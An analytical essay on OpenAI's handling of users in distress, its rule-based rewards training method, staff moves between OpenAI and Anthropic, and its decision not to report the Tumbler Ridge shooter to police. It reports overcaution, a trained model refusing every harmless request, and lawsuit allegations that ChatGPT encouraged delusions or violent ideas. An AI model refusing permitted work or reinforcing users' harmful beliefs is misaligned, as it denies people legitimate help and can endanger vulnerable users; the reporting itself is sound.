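In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users showed signs of three problems in a given week. City AM's *ChatGPT* converts the first estimate to roughly 560,000 people, which implies a total of 800 million weekly users. The table uses that total for all three problems.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
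|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including less explicit signs |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Because some people appear in more than one row, the total must lie between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 2.96 million, if they do not overlap.

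OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed guides to the signs of each problem and using them to detect relevant conversations. It warned that the figures were initial and might change materially, partly because detecting anything so rare is difficult. For example, if 7 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, a system that finds all seven but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users would flag about 17 people, ten of them by mistake. OpenAI said it had to accept some false positives, but did not say how many there were. Its system almost certainly also misses people who hide their distress or express it in ways the guides don't cover.

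The estimates do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of these users would have been unwell anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful. But even if the figures are double the true number, there are still far more cases than a review team could handle. Spending five minutes a week reading each of 1.2 million users' conversations would take 100,000 hours, or the full-time work of 2,500 people. Investigators might help individual users, but most of the help has to come from the chatbot's answers, so the company depends on the people who train it.

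Neither trust-and-safety staff nor alignment researchers could be expected to know the best way to answer someone having a psychotic episode, so OpenAI brought in more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners to write ideal answers and judge the chatbot's. On difficult test conversations, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the problem. OpenAI estimated a larger reduction in ordinary use, 65% to 80%, but it compared the new version with an earlier GPT-5 and used its own definition of a good answer.

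The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. As with Willner's moderators, better instructions would probably remove only part of this disagreement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the MIT lab that had worked on the earlier study also found the new model significantly better in simulated crises, although it still did poorly with users who felt addicted to chatbots.

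### How a policy becomes a reward

Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to emotional over-reliance and early signs of mental distress. In three years at the company, she built its model policy research team, which worked on GPT-4, GPT-5 and OpenAI's reasoning models. She also helped develop training processes for rule-based rewards, a method of training a model on written rules. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Vallone is fifth among the paper's ten authors, who also include Lilian Weng and John Schulman, both of whom held senior safety posts at OpenAI.

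Mu and colleagues wanted to rely less on human raters, whose judgments had caused some problems in their experiments. When comparing answers to people asking about self-harm, some raters preferred those with an American suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. In the first training run on human ratings, the model refused every harmless request in its test set because the ratings included too few examples of bad refusals to teach it that refusing could be wrong.

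The new method starts with two written policies. The content policy defines which requests are unsafe, and the behaviour policy specifies how the model should respond to each kind of request. For example, the model should flatly refuse some criminal requests. If somebody asks for ways to hurt themselves, it should decline gently and acknowledge how they feel. It should answer harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous.

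The researchers then break these policies into simple true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user", and write rules that use the statements to rank answers. A gentle refusal with no criticism might be ideal, a scolding refusal less good, and a list of methods unacceptable. Another language model, the grader, reads each answer and estimates the probability that each statement is true. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to check and improve the grader's instructions.

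Next, a model writes four answers to each of about 6,700 requests. For a request it should refuse, these are one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. A program uses them to work out how much each statement should count. The total reward for an answer is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is mostly the grader's probability for one statement, and each w is the weight the program gives it. For every pair of answers, the program calculates a penalty of max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better), so it tries to put the better answer at least one point ahead.

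In another example with invented numbers, a user asks for ways to hurt themselves. A kind refusal scores 1.0 for helpfulness, a scolding one 0.8 and a list of methods 2.0. If the weights are +1.5 for empathy, −1 for criticism and −3 for forbidden content, and the grader is certain about every statement, the totals are 2.5, −0.2 and −1.0. The responses are in the right order, but the scolding refusal is only 0.8 ahead of the list, which leaves a penalty of 0.2. The program might then make the weight for forbidden content slightly more negative. Once the weights are settled, the engineers train the chatbot to earn a high total reward.

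This makes policies easier to change. If a company decides that refusals should no longer include an apology, its staff can rewrite a rule and refit the weights, which takes a few minutes on a laptop. They still have to retrain the chatbot, but they don't have to pay people to rate thousands of new answers.

### Results and limits

In tests judged by people, a model trained with rule-based rewards wrongly refused about 3% of harmless requests, compared with 15% for a model trained on human safety ratings. But it gave unsafe answers 2.7% of the time, while the other model gave none. Mu and colleagues combine safety and usefulness, weighted equally, in one score. Their model scored 97.1, the model trained on human ratings scored 91.7, and a model with no safety training scored 95.8. A company might still reasonably prefer the more cautious model for questions about suicide, which is a policy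 decision that can't be settled by the score.

The same tests contained 283 requests that should be answered and 70 that should be flatly refused, so they did not cover the gentle refusals intended for people in distress. In separate automated tests, the style of those gentle refusals was poor at first but improved when the researchers included many more such requests in training.

The method also handles a single bad answer better than emotional dependence that grows slowly. A hundred affectionate replies over a month may help to isolate somebody from their friends, even if no single reply breaks a rule. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*, reports that OpenAI had admitted its safety features could "degrade" in long conversations. The company has since added emotional reliance to its routine safety tests and developed evaluations that simulate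 long conversations about mental health. It has also tried giving ChatGPT "safety summaries" to help it recognise risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, so work that began with users in distress could eventually help prevent catastrophic misuse.

Mu and colleagues assume that the company has already agreed on its content and behaviour policies, and they leave the design of those policies out of scope. But turning a policy into precise statements takes the skill that Willner saw in people who write instructions for moderators. Someone with that skill who also understands the training would be useful to both groups.

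### Vallone joins Anthropic

On 15 January 2026, Field reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* (2026) that Vallone had joined Anthropic's alignment team, where she would work under Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI after criticising its priorities. Field doesn't say when Vallone left OpenAI, but in a LinkedIn post a couple of months earlier she had described her research there in the past tense, so she had probably announced her departure by about November 2025.

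Her reasons are also unclear. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* lists her among several people who had recently left and reports that some of them had disagreed with OpenAI about resources and research priorities, but it does not specify whether she was one of them.

Vallone may be doing much the same work at Anthropic as she did at OpenAI. She said she wanted to continue her research by using alignment and fine-tuning, or further training, to shape how Claude behaves in new situations. Anthropic says its alignment team works on developing an "ideal persona" for Claude, as well as researching the risks of AI models. Research on how a model should treat a lonely user was part of model policy at OpenAI, but a very similar question can count as alignment at Anthropic.

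Anthropic's researchers also use written principles to try to prevent the misbehaviour that alignment researchers fear most. In later work, they trained Claude models on documents in line with Claude's constitution, examples of good answers to difficult questions, and varied practice tasks. All three reduced misbehaviour in tests designed to provoke it. There is no evidence that Vallone worked on this, but someone with her experience would have found much of it familiar.

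### The Head of Preparedness

Around the time Vallone left her job, OpenAI was looking for someone to run Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks. Sam Altman advertised the post on X on 27 December 2025, with a salary of $555,000 plus equity. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness*, he wrote that the company had seen a preview that year of the "potential impact of models on mental health". In the same announcement, he asked for help with cybersecurity, biological capabilities and AI systems that can improve themselves.

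This combination was unusual because the product side had until then been partly responsible for mental health. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, was leading an initiative on it, according to *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products* (Paoli, 2025). OpenAI was also facing several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged users' delusions or contributed to suicides, so Altman had reasons to mention mental health even if he did not mean to reorganise the work.

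On 3 February 2026 Sam Altman gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) describes Scandinaro as a former member of an AI safety team at Anthropic. Before that, he was a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on artificially generated training data for Gemini. In the passages about the appointment quoted in Mint's *'Things to move fast': Sam Altman hires ex-Anthropic engineer*, Altman mentioned "severe risks" and Scandinaro "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", but neither mentioned mental health.

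The combination does not seem to have lasted. By August, Scandinaro was working on the implications of self-improving AI, and Simo had moved to a part-time advisory role because of illness, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said that month that cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement each had their own research leaders. OpenAI continued its mental health work elsewhere but had apparently stopped presenting it as part of preparing for catastrophe.

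### Who can cross

Vallone's move shows that someone from the policy side can join an alignment team and keep working on the same subject. It is weaker evidence that the two professions are merging, because she had already led a research team, contributed to well-known training methods and co-authored a machine-learning paper. Todor Markov, who had worked on both sides at OpenAI, also had a technical background.

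Alignment research looks much harder to enter for a lesser-known policy writer. Anthropic conducts all interviews for both of its advertised alignment posts in Python, even though one of them, training models to have "better moral reasoning" and good character, sounds like work for someone who has spent years deciding difficult cases. The company may make exceptions for well-known candidates, and it has not said how it interviewed Vallone.

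There seem to be no public examples of a case reviewer or abuse investigator becoming an alignment researcher. Such moves may still happen unreported, because newspapers cover the departure of a research lead but not an analyst who learned to program and changed teams.

Moves in the other direction are just as hard to find. No alignment researcher is publicly known to have taken a permanent job writing usage rules or reviewing reports of abuse, and at Anthropic's advertised salaries, most would take a pay cut to do so. Scandinaro went from one company's AI safety staff to another's, and his new job was mainly about severe risks. At Anthropic, Sharma led safeguards research rather than enforcement, and the researchers the company temporarily moved to safeguards in 2026 came from outside alignment.

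## When OpenAI should report a dangerous user to the police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, Canada. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier because of conversations about gun violence. Some employees had wanted to tell the police, but the company decided against it.

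### The decision in June 2025

OpenAI's systems for detecting misuse found the account first, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned her for breaking the policy but did not think the case met its threshold for a referral.

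About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the account, and some urged senior management to contact Canadian police, but management refused, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral, as CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports, but the details of the debate come from the Journal and from people suing the company.

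The staff sound more united in the lawsuits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) quotes a victim's mother as saying that 12 employees had wanted to do so. She may have been counting everyone who took part in the debate. No court has tested these claims, and the press reports attribute the decision to management without naming who made it.

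Either way, the disagreement seems to have been between the people who review accounts and the executives above them. Nothing published suggests that alignment researchers took part. *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, an Inshorts summary of a later Journal story, describes a meeting where staff wanted to report more than the 15 to 30 cases OpenAI typically referred each year, while its lawyers argued for users' privacy.

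### The rule in force

OpenAI told the Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The wording differs slightly in other statements from the company. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes one about a "credible or imminent plan", and O'Leary's letter refers to "credible and imminent planning".

If a threat must be both credible and imminent, a believable threat with no date does not qualify. Requiring a plan also excludes some users who pose a risk, because a person can be dangerous without telling a chatbot whom they will attack, how and when. OpenAI has since changed its criteria to allow for users who leave out these details, which suggests that reviewers had given them a lot of weight.

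OpenAI cited the user's privacy as a reason for not reporting her. But British Columbia, which is also suing, says the company's privacy policy for countries such as Canada already allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*). If that is right, the policy let OpenAI call the police without requiring it to, and privacy was a consideration to weigh rather than a legal obstacle.

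### What OpenAI changed and disclosed

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack. Once Van Rootselaar's name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for detecting returning offenders had missed. It reported that account to the police too.

Canadian ministers met OpenAI executives on 24 February, and O'Leary sent her letter two days later. She wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases, and that OpenAI would refer the account to the police if it discovered it today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

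O'Leary dates some of this work to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably begun to revise its criteria before the shooting. Applying the new criteria to old bans might have brought Van Rootselaar's case back to someone's attention. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later asked for this kind of review, covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Solomon said the company had agreed, but *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that its spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit.

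In April Sam Altman apologised to the town. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) reports that the premier of British Columbia called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that month, describes the current procedure. Trained reviewers look at flagged conversations in context and pass the most serious cases to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

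The company has been much less open about the conversations themselves. It refused to show them to the provincial government, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. It also went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), and asked the California judge to keep the full history sealed, arguing that disclosure could harm the police investigation. So outsiders cannot judge whether the messages met the old rule.

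By November 2026 OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in California and had asked the judge to dismiss them. Infobae reports that OpenAI argued it had no duty to warn the police, because the duty one plaintiff relied on applies to licensed psychotherapists. OpenAI also said that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that the user went from sending about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. The province and the school district put the full record at over 29,000 messages, perhaps because they count differently. The lack of any mention of the school supports OpenAI's claim that it saw no specific plan. It is weaker evidence that there was no risk, since OpenAI now accepts that a dangerous user may never mention a target.

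### Why most alarms are false

Reviewers face a hard job even with a very good classifier. Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT has 800 million users and that one in 10 million, or 80 people, is planning violence. A classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else would flag about 79 of the 80, along with about 80,000 people who are not planning violence.

The probability that a flagged user is planning violence is

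p · s / (p · s + (1 − p) · f)

where p is the share of users planning violence, s is the share of them that the classifier catches, and f is the share of other users it wrongly flags. Here the answer is about 0.001, or one in a thousand. Catching the last 1% of dangerous users would add less than one person to the list. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would remove 72,000 innocent people from it, but would still leave about 100 of them for every real case.

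Human review can narrow the list much further. Suppose reviewers pass on 90% of the real cases and 1% of the others, and investigators then have the same rates for the cases they receive.

| Stage | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 80 | About 800 million |
| After the classifier | 79 | 80,000 |
| After the first review | 71 | 800 |
| After the investigation | 64 | 8 |

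People can do this because they see more than the classifier's score. A description of a shooting may belong to a novel, for example, and 20 earlier messages about its characters would make that fairly obvious. But review also misses about 15 of the real cases, far more than the classifier did. The table also overstates how well review works, because its figures assume that investigators and reviewers make different mistakes, and a convincing piece of fiction could fool both. Willner found at Facebook that moderators can disagree even about easy categories, and predicting what a stranger will do is harder.

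At 15 minutes a case, 80,000 reviews take 20,000 hours. That is the work of about ten full-time employees if that many flags arrive in a year, or 500 if that many arrive every week.

### The cost to privacy

In this example, employees read the private conversations of 80,000 people who were planning no violence. Police may then visit eight of those people, which can be frightening and sometimes dangerous. Other users who hear of this may stop discussing violent thoughts with ChatGPT, including some whom it might have persuaded to seek help. In 2021, AI Dungeon's players were angry that staff might read their stories.

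How many wrongful reports are acceptable depends partly on values, which a better classifier can't settle. Suppose a police visit would prevent one planned attack in four, and that wrongly reporting someone does a thousandth as much harm as an attack. Reporting is then worthwhile if the chance that the person is planning violence exceeds about 0.4%. The 871 people left after the first review have an average chance of 8%, so OpenAI should report them all, even though 800 are innocent. Someone who thinks a wrongful report does a twentieth as much harm as an attack would report only above about 17%, and so would wait for the investigation.

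Given the 15 to 30 referrals a year, OpenAI seems to have set its threshold high, but it's unclear whether it was too high because nobody knows how many users were planning violence. Reviewers also get little feedback on their decisions. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, reviewers can't tell whether the visit prevented one.

The law professor Michael Geist opposes making companies report more to the police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he favours greater openness about how they handle such cases, and he warns elsewhere that regulating chatbots through Canada's planned law on online harms could revive old concerns about surveillance. A reporting duty might also backfire. A company liable only for threats its staff have seen has a reason to review fewer conversations, while one liable for every threat it fails to report has a reason to send the police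 far too many. Neither effect excuses a company for not reporting a serious threat it has already found on review.

### A much higher bar for catastrophe

OpenAI has another procedure for dangerous uses of its models, but the Tumbler Ridge shooting falls far below its threshold. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, deals with "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that it still applied the framework to a new model in September.

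Under the framework, OpenAI closely tracks three kinds of capability, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability must create a plausible risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. A school shooting does not meet these criteria, although its harm is impossible to remedy, because it kills too few people to count as severe and people could carry one out long before 2021.

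OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a lower threshold, but the shooting falls below that too. The framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. It also covers a model that acts on its own in a way that would be murder if a person did it, but it has no corresponding category for a user who shoots people.

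### How one company came to have both

The procedure for police referrals follows the pattern of social media moderation, while the other framework came from OpenAI's Preparedness team.

| | Police referral | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A user | A model |
| Timing | After a worrying conversation | Before release, and during development at the highest risk level |
| Evidence | Messages, account history, patterns of behaviour | Capability tests, expert red-teaming, sometimes laboratory studies |
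| Experts | Trained reviewers, with mental health and behavioural specialists | Specialists in the tracked risks, such as biology |
| Escalation | Reviewers, then investigators, then the police | Safety Advisory Group, then OpenAI's leadership, with oversight by a board committee |
| Strongest response | A ban and a police report | No release, or a halt to development |

OpenAI has moved at least one subject, persuasion, from one side to the other. Its Preparedness Framework originally covered persuasion, but the 2025 version drops it because it does not fit the definition of severe harm. OpenAI now handles political manipulation through usage rules, its Model Spec and investigations of misuse.

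The procedures also depend on each other. Under the framework, OpenAI can justify releasing a dangerous model by showing that monitoring will catch malicious users before they do too much harm. This monitoring combines automated detection with human enforcement, as the review of Van Rootselaar's account did. She returned on a second account without OpenAI noticing, and someone trying to make a biological weapon would have at least as much reason to try that. A failure in ordinary enforcement is therefore also evidence about whether monitoring would catch catastrophic misuse, even if the case is too small for the framework to cover.

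### Which harm should come first

The case for giving priority to users like Van Rootselaar rests on evidence and responsibility. People do commit mass shootings, the victims are identifiable, and a company can examine its records to find out what it missed. In June 2025 OpenAI also had information about a particular person that the police may have lacked, which gave it a reason to act even if ChatGPT had nothing to do with her intentions. The "net new" criterion excludes this reason because it concerns only what AI makes possible.

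The case for focusing on catastrophic risk is that so many people could be harmed at once. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. If the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 10,000 people is one in a thousand each year, the expected toll is ten deaths a year, slightly more than at Tumbler Ridge. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected toll is one death every ten years. Past cases can't show which probability is closer to the truth, though experiments can at least show whether a model has the abilities such an attack would require. The framework says that preventing harms "that have never been realized" may require significant safeguards.

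Where to spend the next dollar also depends on how much harm it would prevent, which comparing the tolls doesn't show. A team that already employs many biologists may gain little from another, and OpenAI has enough money to hire both a biologist and a case reviewer. The conflict is sharper over executives' time and how much the company will inconvenience ordinary users, but nobody has shown that work on catastrophic risk led to the June 2025 decision. The reported objections were about the threshold and privacy.

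Somebody who accepts the argument from scale can therefore still think that OpenAI should have called the police. A phone call would have taken almost no effort compared with a programme of biological testing. Choosing a general rule was harder, because it would also apply to many people who seemed equally dangerous but never hurt anyone.

### What each method would miss

A company that relied only on trust-and-safety methods would learn mostly from what users had already done. It could miss a new model's ability to help make a pathogen until somebody asked for that help, and the first person to ask might succeed. It might also miss a model that did something dangerous on its own, because there would be no suspicious account to investigate.

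A company that relied only on capability tests and alignment research would have had no reason to notice Van Rootselaar. Her conversations would not have changed a model's score on a biology test, and a model can behave exactly as its designers intended while talking to someone who later kills people. Even if the model refuses to help, that person can still find a gun. Somebody has to connect the messages, decide how serious they are and know whom to call.

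The lawsuits raise the question of whether ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's violent ideas, and answering it needs both kinds of expertise. British Columbia alleges that it did, and criticises OpenAI's Model Spec for telling the model to "assume best intentions". An investigator could trace how her messages changed over the months, and an alignment researcher could test whether the model tends to encourage other users in the same way and whether its training caused this. OpenAI has the records and the model, but does not seem to have said whether it has done either analysis.
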